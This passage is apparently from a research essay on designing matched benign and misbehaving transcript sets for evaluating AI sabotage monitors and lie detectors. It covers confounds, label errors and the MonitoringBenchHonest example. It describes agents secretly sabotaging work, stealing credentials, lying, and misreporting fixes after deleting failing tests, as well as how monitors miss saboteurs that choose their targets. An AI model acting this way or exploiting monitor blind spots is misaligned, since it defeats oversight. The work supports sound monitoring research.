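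Sometimes a phrase that gives away a response's label also changes what the label should be. In the test where a hint contradicts a model's earlier answer, Hollinsworth and colleagues excluded responses that mentioned the "answer key" the hint had supplied. A model that openly says it used the key is hardly being deceptive, so excluding these responses makes the labels in the misbehaving half more accurate. They allowed such mentions in the reasoning because their main results left the reasoning out.

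### When a feature has two causes

Joshi and colleagues point out that a single feature can be both an artifact and real evidence. In natural language inference, "not" often creates a contradiction, but crowd workers also overused it when asked to write contradictions. Transcript length, file access and talk of secrecy are likewise associated with misbehavior partly because they are real evidence of it and partly because of how the examples were produced.

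Equalizing such a feature removes the evidence along with the artifact. In the earlier worked example, misbehaving agents opened more unnecessary files than honest ones, and the average difference was 1.5 units. Suppose that the evaluators' instructions to explore account for 0.5 of this and the sabotage accounts for 1.0. A real saboteur would then differ from honest agents by 1.0 on this feature and by 0.5 on the rest of the score, so the monitor's true AUROC would be

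$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.0+0.5}{\sqrt{2+2}}\right)=\Phi(0.75)=0.77.$$

The original set gives 0.84, which is too high. Matching on the number of files gives 0.64 within pairs or 0.60 when pooled, both too low. If the evaluators instead remove the instruction to explore and rerun the attacks, the difference falls to 1.0 and the test gives 0.77. They can do this without knowing how much each cause contributed.

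Two causes of a length difference can also cancel out. If sabotage adds six steps and editing removes six, the halves will have equal average lengths and appear well matched. In deployment, where transcripts aren't edited, the saboteurs' transcripts would be six steps longer. An evaluator would not find this problem by looking only at the averages, but reviewing the procedure would show that only the attacks were edited.

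The ideal procedure treats both halves identically except for whatever produces the misbehavior. OpenAI does something similar in its intervention-style evaluations of monitorability, sampling a model several times on the same problem with and without an intervention. Apart from chance, any difference between the two groups must come from the intervention. That includes unwanted effects, such as phrases copied from the prompt, so the prompt's wording still matters.

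Someone who inherits a finished set may be unable to rerun the attacks, and the matched and unmatched results may both be wrong. In that case, they should report both. The true figure will often lie between them, as it does here, but it can fall outside that range when causes cancel each other out.

### Giving the honest agent a harmless second task

In most sabotage tests, the attacking agent has two tasks and the honest agent has one. Switching between tasks takes extra steps and may make the work look disorganized. A monitor could pick up these differences without detecting any harm.

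An evaluator can control for the effect of having a second task by giving the benign agents a harmless one, such as tidying a folder. If their step counts then rise to match the attackers', the attackers' extra steps probably come from having two tasks, as Kucukkurt and Elasky suggest.

The objection is that pursuing a second goal may be exactly what the monitor should detect. An agent that secretly does something its user didn't request is worrying even if the result is harmless this time. *Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026) found that a monitor reacted more to departures from the assigned task than to direct harm. Whether that is a fault depends on the monitor's purpose.

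Hollinsworth and colleagues asked their agents about side tasks in different ways, including whether they did anything the user didn't ask for and whether they took actions towards a hidden side task. After a secret placebo task, the truthful answer to both questions is yes. Using secret placebos as the benign half is therefore overmatching for a monitor meant to catch hidden goals, because it would penalize the monitor for correctly flagging them. Secret placebos would be a fair comparison for a monitor meant only to catch harmful actions.

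The user can instead request the second task openly. The agent still has to switch between tasks, but it has no hidden goal, so the benign label is correct. However, if the benign transcripts contain two requested tasks and the misbehaving ones contain only one, the monitor can tell them apart by counting requests. The attacking agent therefore needs an open second task in addition to its secret one. That equalizes the requests but gives the attacking agent three tasks and the honest agent two, so some of the original imbalance returns.

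For these reasons, a placebo group works better alongside the ordinary benign runs than in place of them. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of sabotage runs, 60% of runs with a secret harmless task and 5% of ordinary honest runs. It is evidently good at detecting hidden goals but much worse at distinguishing harmful ones from harmless ones. Merging the last two groups into one benign half would hide this.

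### The limits of balancing

Some language researchers would match far more than this. In their ideal dataset, no single feature predicts the label, because they consider a dataset too easy, in some sense, if one does. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts this with the causal view, on which a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can't fully succeed without destroying the data. Their example is the XOR function, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The table below applies their numbers to an invented case in which an agent may or may not delete some backups but always reports that it did exactly what the user asked.

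| User asked for the deletion | Agent deleted the backups | Original label | Label of the added example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (0) | No (0) | Benign (0) | Misbehaving (1) |
| No (0) | Yes (1) | Misbehaving (1) | Benign (0) |
| Yes (1) | No (0) | Misbehaving (1) | Benign (0) |
| Yes (1) | Yes (1) | Benign (0) | Misbehaving (1) |

With the original four labels, each single feature is balanced. Half of the agents that deleted the backups misbehaved, and so did half of those asked to delete them. A model can still learn the pattern by comparing the request with the action. Balancing the pairs of features requires adding four examples with the opposite labels, which leaves the model nothing to learn.

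The same argument applies to longer texts. If the longest document has *n* words and every combination of up to *n* words is equally common under each label, then whole documents are balanced too, and the data contain no signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps the useful ones, but they accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models generalize.

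Their argument concerns training data, where too much balancing stops a model from learning. In a test set, too much balancing can instead hide a monitor's existing ability to detect misbehavior. If every combination of the features available to a monitor is equally common in both halves of the set, its scores will have the same distribution in both and its AUROC will be 0.5, however good it is. This limit depends on the monitor's inputs, so a probe may still find a difference in the activations when the halves can't be told apart from the text.

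Balancing single features is sometimes right for a test. On the original four rows, a monitor that flags every deletion scores 0.5, while one that checks whether each deletion was requested scores 1. This works because honest users sometimes ask for backups to be deleted. But hardly any honest task involves sending a customer database to a stranger, so balancing that feature would require very odd benign transcripts or incorrect labels.

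Filtering can gradually reach the same limit. Dataset builders sometimes discard examples that a model solves easily, then repeat the process with stronger models. Schwartz and Stanovsky expect this to end with examples that have no usable signal. An evaluator who kept discarding pairs that a classifier could separate would eventually discard the detectable misbehavior, so it makes sense to stop once the known artifacts are gone.

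Balancing one feature also tends to introduce others. Joshi and colleagues compared two sets of sentence pairs in which most or all of the second sentence's words appear in the first, but the second doesn't follow from the first. The same model was right on 93.6% of the pairs from an ordinary dataset and 56.2% of those from a purpose-built one, which also required it to understand constructions rare in the ordinary data, such as the passive voice. Similarly, an evaluator who wants benign transcripts with large file transfers may have to use backup or migration tasks, and the result will then depend partly on how well the monitor understands those tasks.

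### Context is a choice of question

The rule to match context applies when the evaluator wants to know whether a monitor recognizes misbehavior. Sometimes the evaluator instead wants to know how well the monitor predicts misbehavior using everything it can see, including the task.

Suppose 60% of real misbehavior happens on server tasks, but only 10% of benign work does. A monitor that flags every server task and ignores what the agent did has an AUROC of ½ + (0.6 − 0.1)/2, or 0.75. On a set matched by task, its AUROC is 0.5. Both figures are correct, but the 0.75 would matter to a company deciding which transcripts its staff should read first, and the 0.5 to one that already knows server work is risky and wants to find the saboteur among its server agents.

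Schwartz and Stanovsky make a related case for leaving some correlations in place, arguing that language models should be able to interpret incomplete information as people do, by relying on what is usually true. When a transcript is ambiguous, a monitor might reasonably rely on how often agents misbehave on that kind of task.

It is hard to know how often that is. In a staged test, the mix of tasks in the misbehaving half reflects where the evaluators chose to stage sabotage, and there are too few natural cases to correct it. A capable saboteur may also choose its tasks. Shenoy and colleagues found suggestive evidence that auditors identified less of the sabotage when the saboteur could pick which experiments to attack. A monitor that relied on the usual pattern of tasks might do badly against such a saboteur.

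Matching on task is therefore the better default. An evaluator who also wants the total predictive value should estimate it on an unmatched set, with a task mix based on real cases, and report it separately.

### Advice for common features

| Feature | Common reasons for a difference | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Task and subject | Evaluators stage sabotage where it is easy | Match, unless the aim is to measure total predictive use |
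| Model and version | Some models refuse to misbehave | Match |
| Tools, permissions and available files | The halves come from different environments | Match what the agent could use, and leave free what it did use |
| Step and time limits | The halves come from different test settings | Match |
| General working instructions | Only the attacker has coaching | Give both agents the instructions they would have in deployment |
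| Number of tasks | Only the attacker has a second task | Leave free, and add a separate placebo group |
| Steps taken and total length | Sabotage takes extra work, or evaluators edited one half | Use the same limits and editing for both halves, then leave free |
| Tool labels and file formats | The halves come from different software | Generate both halves with the same software |
| Credentials read and data sent | The agent is stealing, doing its job or being careless | Leave free, and include tasks with honest reasons for both |
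| Mistakes and failed commands | The agent is sabotaging the work or is simply fallible | Leave free, and keep ordinary mistakes in the benign half |
| Phrases from the elicitation prompt | The agent copies the prompt | Reword the prompt and run the agent again |
| Reasoning about secrecy | The agent has a plan, or the prompt asks for secrecy | Leave free, vary the prompt and compare with unprompted cases |
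| Writing style | The halves have different authors or editors | Match the model and the editing, then leave free |

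## How sure are the labels on each half of a pair?

Matching assumes that one transcript in each pair contains misbehavior and the other doesn't. If a supposed lie was an honest mistake, the pair contains two honest transcripts. A perfect monitor would score 0.5 on average on such pairs, and a monitor could beat that only by responding to something irrelevant. Close matching makes correct labels more important, because it leaves few other differences between the halves.

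Labels for sabotage can be fairly secure when they rest on what happened, since an evaluator can check, for example, whether an agent copied a database. Labels for deception also depend on what the model believed and was trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. An apparent case of strategic deception may instead be a reflex, a performance or a sincere statement.

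### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

Other cases are harder to label. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarizes loan applications and a second copy decides on them. The training rewards the model for favoring certain nationalities but penalizes summaries that mention nationality. The model learns to describe the disfavored applicants more critically, which passes the information to the second copy without incurring the penalty. It may be deliberately hiding its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues would guess habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say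 finding out would take an investigation. One approach is to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behavior changes. A model that was hiding its reasons would be expected to act differently if it believed the audience already knew them.

Role-play makes labels uncertain for a different reason. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models stay honest under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. After a possible breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer opens with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and continues like a short story, assuring the President that the documents are safe. MASK's rule would label this dishonest because it contradicts the system prompt, but the model may be writing a character's lie, as a novelist does, without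 trying to deceive the user.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to receive prompts like MASK's in real use. All except Gemma, the smallest, judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. These answers are only moderate evidence that models treat the scenarios as fiction, because a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks.

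Third, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then described itself as Qwen, which contradicts what it says under other prompts, so an evaluator might label the answer a lie. The researchers followed up with "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" This almost always made Gemini return to its real identity after a MASK prompt, but usually not after the Qwen prompt. Gemini gave up the Qwen identity only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived, jailbreak-like prompts. All four models the team asked also rated the Qwen prompts far more plausible than MASK's.

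Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt seems to have changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its answer honest. They considered whether Gemini was merely obeying the system prompt, but rejected this because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. But an obedient model with unchanged beliefs might behave the same way, because permission to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend but doesn't obviously cancel a plain statement of identity. The distinction between believing and obeying may not be sharp anyway. Smith and colleagues say that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behavior, and an identity that survives most questioning comes close to meeting that standard.

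### When the edit changes the belief

Changed beliefs are especially damaging to matched pairs because evaluators often create the misbehaving half by changing the prompt. Suppose an evaluator asks Gemini who made it, once with an ordinary prompt and once with the Qwen prompt, and labels the second answer a lie. The evaluator meant the Qwen prompt to change the model's honesty but not its belief. If it changed the belief instead, both answers are honest. A working lie detector would score 0.5 on pairs like this, while one that detected the Qwen prompt would score 1, so the evaluator would choose the wrong detector.

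Von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the same prompt, using a flat-earther and other characters. This removes the clue in the prompt but doesn't show whether the model believes what it says. They define a lie as any statement that contradicts the default assistant's belief, which they establish by asking each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt. They chose this definition because users see the same false content whatever role the model is playing.

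If the character's beliefs determine the labels instead, every label flips and an AUROC of *x* becomes 1 − *x*. The probe that fell to 0.328 on Llama would score 0.672, and its 0.171 on Gemma 4 31B would become 0.829. The same probe looks broken or fairly good depending on whose beliefs count. But it doesn't just follow whatever belief appears in the prompt, since on Gemma 4 it scored almost perfectly in a test where a character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.

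Cooney and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the model must know that it is lying in the context where it lies. They note that some earlier work counts a false statement as a lie if the model holds the opposite belief in any context. Gemini's claim to be Qwen could be honest under the strict definition and a lie under the looser one.

Making a prompt more realistic reduces role-play but raises the risk of changing the model's belief. Smith and colleagues found that a false identity had to be fairly plausible before Gemini seemed to believe it, and that implausible scenarios looked like fiction to the models. It is probably safer to change only the model's reason to lie. For example, both halves could state that a safety guard failed, while only one adds that reporting the failure will bring a fine.

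### Labeling falsehoods instead of intent

An evaluator can avoid the question of intent by asking only whether the model said something it believes is false. The best-known test set that does this is Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025). It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models across seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark defines a model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. For example, when a model is instructed to deceive, its reply counts as a lie if it gets wrong a statement that the model otherwise gets right (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

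This rule separates lies from ignorance, and an evaluator can apply it without deciding whether the model was scheming, obeying or trying to prevent harm. Falsehoods are also easier to elicit than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues add that a falsehood detector could help catch strategic deceivers, because an evaluator could question a model after it finishes its work and use the detector to check whether its answers were lies.

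The rule can also produce labels that nobody could assign from the reply alone. In one Liars' Bench dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Llama 3.3 70B replied with exactly "I do not know the answer." 190 times. The denial was a lie in 78 cases, where the model had shown that it did know, and honest in the other 112. As Al Zami and colleagues note, the questions still differ, so a detector might pick up something about them.

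Smith and colleagues think the falsehood approach may be promising but doubt it avoids their three problems. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase might believe its answer is false, or it might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It's unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a false assertion. A prompt can still change the model's belief. The approach also excludes statements that mislead without being false, including many of the omissions in DolusChat. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who adopt the approach for FIBS, say they don't aim to detect misleading truths or intent.

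They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The transcript contains clear evidence of the fact, for example in the result of a tool call.
- The model states the fact once the evaluator removes the pressure to deny it and changes as little else as possible.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

FIBS relies mainly on the first kind, because the transcript then determines the label for any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their labels with Claude Fable 5's judgments and estimated an error rate of 0.74%. That rate suggests they applied their definition consistently, but it can't show that a model believed the tool result it had read.

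### Labels from reasoning, training and real use

If a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, the label "deceptive" is hard to dispute. But an evaluator who relies on reasoning will label a transcript benign when the model deceives without writing down its intent. The test then can't show whether a monitor detects deception or only talk about deception. Smith and colleagues also warn that future models may reason less in words, or learn to hide their plans.

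One proposed way to make the labels more certain is to train a known belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it. But ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's behavior and may not change its beliefs. Training on documents about an invented fact only sometimes instills the belief, so an evaluator still has to check whether the model holds it. This becomes harder as the model gets better at hiding the belief.

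Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models of this kind and found limited evidence that most of them held the intended beliefs. The strongest case was a family trained to believe that the user is a man, or a woman, and to deny knowing it. Cooney and colleagues tested such models on tasks where gender matters but nobody asks about it, such as translating a sentence into a language with gendered verb forms. One earlier model meant to believe the user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time. Their own versions acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases with Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% with Qwen 3.6 27B. Even a model with a firm belief wouldn't reach 100%, because many tasks allow an answer that ignores gender.

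A model's answers about itself can also be unreliable. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of these trained models, falsely confessed to four hidden behaviors on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Any such check is also partly circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, as Cooney and colleagues point out, so the test contains only lies that people already know how to detect.

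Natural cases avoid some of these difficulties because agents act as well as talk. If an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that it fixed the bug, the deletion is evidence against the report. Smith and colleagues favor more such work but expect labeling to be at least as hard, since real transcripts allow more innocent explanations. In 2025 they thought it quite possible that models didn't yet deceive strategically in natural settings. By October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues could cite several incidents in which agents had tried to mislead people while seemingly aware that their overseers would object. An evaluator using such a case still has to rule out a reflex or a misunderstanding.

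### Some lies are easier to detect than others

A label can be correct and still too broad. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) took a simple probe trained with examples from DolusChat and tested it on four kinds of lie by Mistral Small 3.1 24B. For comparison, they trained other probes on half of each test dataset and tested them on the other half. Those probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive.

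| The lie | AUROC of the general probe | AUROC of a probe trained on that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity or trait, on instruction | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The high scores in the last column may again come from shortcuts that work on both halves of a dataset. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking only whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 for Llama's denials of hazardous knowledge.

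Detection is much harder when the wording is the same. Al Zami and colleagues built detectors from the difference between a model's activations in honest and in deceptive roles. On Llama's 190 identical replies, these detectors did no better than the range for random directions in the activations. Another detector, based on the contrast between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third.

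The form of the lie also matters, but no form is consistently the best to train on. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations, and the best choice depended on the test dataset and the model layer. Natarajan and colleagues got better results by matching the probe to the kind of deception. Their standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because they chose after seeing the scores. In a fairer test, on artificial data where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

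An average over all these kinds of lie depends on the proportion of each kind, as it did with DolusChat's instructed and unprompted lies. An evaluator should therefore record the kind of lie with each pair.

### What label errors do to the AUROC

Suppose a share *q* of the transcripts in the misbehaving half are really benign, and a share *r* of those in the benign half really contain misbehavior. Let *A* be the monitor's true AUROC, and assume a wrongly labeled transcript scores like any other transcript of its true class. A comparison between one transcript from each half then falls into one of four cases.

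| Misbehaving half | Benign half | Probability | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label right | Label right | (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) | *A* |
| Label wrong | Label wrong | *qr* | 1 − *A* |
| Label right | Label wrong | (1 − *q*)*r* | ½ |
| Label wrong | Label right | *q*(1 − *r*) | ½ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

$$\text{observed AUROC}=0.5+(1-q-r)(A-0.5).$$

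With a true AUROC of 0.95, *q* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.05, the observed AUROC is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.84. Even a perfect monitor would score 0.875. An evaluator who has estimated *q* and *r* by checking a sample can reverse the calculation and recover 0.95 from the observed score.

Errors of this kind shrink the gaps between monitors but don't change their order unless *q* and *r* add up to more than 1. They also can't lower a better-than-chance monitor's score to below 0.5, so random mislabeling doesn't explain the 0.13 in Moustafa and colleagues' results.

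Label errors do much more damage at low false-positive rates. With the same *q* and *r*, suppose an evaluator sets the threshold so that a perfect monitor flags 1% of the benign half. Real misbehavior makes up 5% of that half and gets the highest scores, so the monitor flags only a fifth of it. The monitor also flags a fifth of the real misbehavior in the other half, but 20% of that half is benign. The perfect monitor therefore appears to catch only 16% of the misbehaving half.

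Label error rates can plausibly be this high or higher. Cooney and colleagues used a model that doesn't refuse hazardous questions to check the answer key for the Liars' Bench dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B chooses answers to such questions. The model disagreed with the key on 34% of the responses labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. If every disagreement were a label error, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.95 would have a measured AUROC of 0.74.

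That is probably too pessimistic, because the checking model can be wrong and because a lie depends on what Llama believes, which may differ from the truth. If Llama believes a wrong answer in the answer key and then gives a different answer under pressure, it is lying even if the new answer is correct. For FIBS, by contrast, an error rate of 0.74% in each half would lower an AUROC of 0.95 only to 0.943.

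### When the errors depend on the score

The formula fails if the evaluator and the monitor tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a test has 100 lies and 100 honest answers, and the intention to lie appears in the model's reasoning for 60 of the lies. One monitor reads the reasoning and scores those 60 lies 10 and everything else 0. A probe scores all 100 lies 10 and every honest answer 0. The true AUROC is 0.80 for the reasoning monitor and 1 for the probe.

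If the evaluator now labels the answers by reading the reasoning, the 40 silent lies end up in the benign half. The monitor's AUROC rises to 1 because its misses count as correct, and the probe's falls to 0.86 because its correct detections count as false alarms. If the evaluator discards the silent lies instead, both score 1 and the probe's advantage disappears. In Cooney and colleagues' test, this kind of discarding favored the monitor that read the reasoning.

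Labels from a language model can favor similar monitors. In one MASK scenario, a visitor asks an assistant at a church whether the staff know of any rodents. The assistant admits that they do but invents reassuring details, such as a pest control company already at work. MASK checks only whether the reply contradicts the fact that the staff know, so it labels the reply honest. A language model that read the whole transcript called it deceptive, and Smith and colleagues often agreed with that model when the two labels conflicted. But if they had used its verdicts as the correct labels, the same model would have scored perfectly as a monitor. Screening benign transcripts with a language model carries a similar risk, because it removes those that a similar monitor would have flagged.

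Errors that depend on the score can also make a monitor look worse than the formula predicts. Suppose all the labels in the misbehaving half are right, but 5% of the benign half is mislabeled misbehavior so blatant that it outscores everything else. A perfect monitor would then have an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.975 if the errors were random.

Labels are less likely to share a monitor's mistakes if they come from evidence that no monitor in the test can see. For a lie, that evidence could be the model's answers to the same question without pressure, and for data theft, a record of whether the stolen file arrived.

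## How is a matched set built, step by step?

MonitoringBenchHonest, a set of benign transcripts that Kucukkurt and Elasky released in 2026, is a useful worked example because the two researchers explain most of their decisions and publish the counts behind them. It supplements MonitoringBench, a collection of 2,644 successful attacks in BashArena, an environment where an agent does system administration through a command line. In each attack, the agent also pursues one of four harmful goals, which include weakening a firewall and stealing credentials (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026, *Back to Basics*).

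Kucukkurt and Elasky took 550 of the existing attacks and built a benign half to match them. They could choose every setting for the benign runs, but they could only edit the attacks.

| Feature | Benign runs | Attacks | What they did | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, and runs per task | Free to choose | 116 tasks | Copied the attacks | Context, rightly matched |
| Model | Free to choose | Claude Opus 4.5 | Copied the attacks | Context, rightly matched |
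| Parallel tool calls | Free to choose | Off | Copied the attacks | Context, matched at some cost in realism |
| Final "submit" step | In 100% | In 78% | Cut it from both halves | Mostly an artifact, partly removed |
| Name of the command argument | "command" | "cmd" | Edited the benign runs | Artifact, removed |
| Steps, without "submit" | 24.4 | 27.0 | Left unequal | Mostly a consequence |
| Characters in tool calls | About 31,200 | About 27,500 | Left unequal | Consequence and artifact mixed |
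| Coaching | None | Detailed | Left unequal | Source of artifacts |

### Task, model and settings

For the benign half, Kucukkurt and Elasky ran each task as many times as it appeared among the attacks, an average of 4.7 runs per task. If only the list of tasks matched, a monitor could score well just by recognizing the task. Suppose both halves contain the same two tasks, but one task supplies 90% of the attacks and 10% of the benign runs. A monitor that flags every run of that task has an AUROC of ½ + (0.9 − 0.1)/2, or 0.9.

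MonitoringBench includes only successful attacks, so it probably overrepresents tasks on which sabotage is easy. Giving the benign half the same task frequencies reproduces this skew. The label then can't be predicted from the task alone, but neither half has the mix of tasks that a company would see.

Using one model avoids a problem in METR's collection. Its transcripts come from 21 models, but METR used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet for runs prompted to underperform or sabotage, because other models followed those instructions less reliably. A classifier trained on the whole collection could therefore learn to recognize Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR tried telling its monitors which model had produced each transcript, and their performance didn't change. This is only mildly reassuring, because those monitors weren't trained on the set and so had no way to learn that the model's name was a clue.

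Parallel tool calls let an agent issue several commands in one step. The attacks came from runs with this feature off. With it on, the benign agent would have done the same work in fewer steps, and a monitor could have identified the attacks by step count. It was therefore right to turn the feature off for the benign runs too, but Kucukkurt and Elasky point out that current models use parallel calls extensively. Both halves of the set are now unrealistic in the same way, so comparing them won't show how much that matters. Fixing this would require new attacks run with parallel calls on.

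### Two artifacts in the tool calls

An agent in BashArena ends its work by calling a "submit" tool. Every benign run did so, but 22% of the attacks didn't, because an attack can reach its goal without submitting. A monitor that flags every transcript with no submit call would have an AUROC of 0.61.

A real saboteur would usually have to hand in the work it was given, or its user would notice. The missing submissions therefore reflect how MonitoringBench defines a successful attack more than how saboteurs behave. Kucukkurt and Elasky cut the submission step from every transcript that had one. This removes the obvious marker but doesn't make the endings alike. Some attacks that never submitted may stop with the main task half done, while the benign runs mostly stop at a natural end. Kucukkurt and Elasky could instead have kept only the 429 attacks that submitted and dropped 121 benign runs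 on the same tasks. That would have removed a fifth of the data but left complete endings in both halves.

The "cmd" label, which separated the two halves perfectly, was a much bigger threat. A software change between the two rounds of generation seems a more likely explanation than the one Kucukkurt and Elasky give, which is that the label was a preference of the runs. A model's preferences usually have exceptions, and there were none in over 22,000 calls.

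Editing only one half is usually risky. Here it was safe for any monitor that reads text, because the edit was uniform and the two labels produce identical output. It may not be safe for a probe on the agent's activations, because if the benign agent would naturally write "command", then "cmd" is unexpected in every edited call, and the activations may reflect that. Rerunning the benign half with the software used for the attacks would have avoided the problem.

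### What stayed unequal

Kucukkurt and Elasky report that the attacks average 27.8 steps, but their tool counts add up to only 27.0. The submit step probably explains the difference. They give two totals for the attacks' command-line calls, 12,422 and 11,993, which differ by 429, exactly 78% of 550. The 27.8 average therefore seems to include submit steps, while the benign average of 24.4 leaves them out. Excluding submit steps from both averages reduces the gap between them from 3.4 steps to 2.6.

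If removing redundant checks only shortened the attacks, the original attacks were at least 2.6 steps longer than the benign runs. Something about the attacks must have added those steps, whether the sabotage itself, the switching between two tasks, or the coaching. The gap might be larger in deployment, where nobody shortens the transcripts.

The same reasoning doesn't work for characters. The attacks have about 3,700 fewer characters, and both the editing and the attackers' choice of tools could have reduced the count. Anyone with both the unedited and edited attacks could measure how much of the difference came from editing by counting the characters it removed.

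Kucukkurt and Elasky considered lengthening the benign runs to match the attacks' step count but decided against it, because the benign runs already had more characters and extra steps would widen that gap. At the benign average of 1,281 characters per step, adding 2.6 steps would have nearly doubled the gap, to about 7,100 characters. Matching step counts would also have been overmatching, to the extent that sabotage causes the attacks' extra steps.

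Smaller differences remain in the choice of tools. Benign runs called a Python tool 187 times, and attacks called it 22 times. A rule that treats any transcript with a Python call as benign would have an AUROC of at most 0.67, and only if each of the 187 benign calls were in a different transcript. The real figure is probably well below that, but a classifier could combine this difference with others.

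The most troublesome difference is that only the attacking agent was coached, because it performed poorly without coaching. Coaching could change how an agent works even when it isn't sabotaging anything. To test this, evaluators could run a side experiment of about 50 runs in which the honest agent gets equally detailed guidance on the main task. If it then used the text editor less and the command line more, as the attackers did, coaching would explain at least part of that difference.

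Written reasoning is another feature to check. Ben-Levi and colleagues say that all of the agent's reasoning has been removed from MonitoringBench's hardest attacks. Kucukkurt and Elasky don't mention reasoning among the features they controlled. If benign runs kept their reasoning while the attacks had none, the presence of reasoning would be as good a marker as "cmd".

### Screening the benign half

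"Benign" in this set means the agent had no sabotage goal, but a clumsy agent can do harmful things by accident. Kucukkurt and Elasky therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol score each benign run, using MonitoringBench's monitor prompt and descriptions of all four sabotage goals. Twelve runs scored 7 or more. They replaced each of these with a new run, which also had to pass the screening. This kept the number of runs per task equal.

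Nine of the twelve were the runs in which the agent read a secret database key and used it in ways the task didn't require. These nine came from only five tasks. In the other three runs, the agent installed software from unauthorized addresses. Kucukkurt and Elasky argue that keeping such runs in the set with a benign label would add label noise and unfairly penalize good monitors.

The point about labels is fair, but honest, clumsy runs also cause many false alarms, and the screening removed the clearest examples. Twelve is a large number compared with Kimi K3's 13 false alarms on the final set.

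The replacements also left the benign half with no runs in which an honest agent misused the key, which had sometimes happened on those five tasks. A monitor that treats any misuse of the key as proof of sabotage will therefore never be wrong on these tasks, though it sometimes would be in deployment.

The problem is even worse for Kucukkurt and Elasky's intended use, which is expensive monitoring rather than cheap checks on large volumes of transcripts. In a sequence of monitors like OpenAI's, the expensive ones read mainly what a cheap one has already flagged. Clumsy honest runs would be far more common among those transcripts than in ordinary work, and the expensive monitors' main task would be to distinguish them from sabotage.

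Medical researchers know these problems well. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) warn that healthy controls in such studies tend to be the "healthiest of the healthy", which makes false positives look too rare. They also describe incorporation bias, which arises when the test under study helps to decide who counts as ill. Kucukkurt and Elasky don't report GPT-5.6 Sol as a monitor, but testing it on this set with the same prompt would introduce a similar bias, because the set already excludes its worst false alarms.

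In an online comment, monika j, who was helping to develop a monitoring benchmark based on BashArena, argued against cleaning up honest runs. She said that mildly suspicious behavior is part of the realistic baseline, and that a sanitized set would make the threshold too low, so the monitor would flag most behavior in deployment. The benchmark instead labels runs by outcome. A run is an attack if the agent opened the firewall to an unauthorized address, and honest if it didn't, even if it had good reason to edit the firewall's rules.

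The advantage of an outcome rule is that the label doesn't depend on any monitor's opinion. It might not make all twelve runs usable, however, because an honest agent that installs software from an unauthorized address may have achieved one of the sabotage goals by accident, and then neither label fits well.

It would be better to keep such runs as a third group and report results with and without them. Pavlou and colleagues recommend this for unclear medical results, citing a pooled analysis of heart scans. When the analysts counted unreadable scans as errors, the AUROC was 0.93. Other ways of handling them, including leaving them out, gave 0.96 to 0.99. Excluding unclear cases is common. *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test*, a 2026 review of a blood test for bacterial infection, reports that all but three of the studies excluded patients with unclear diagnoses or middling scores.

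### Results on the finished set

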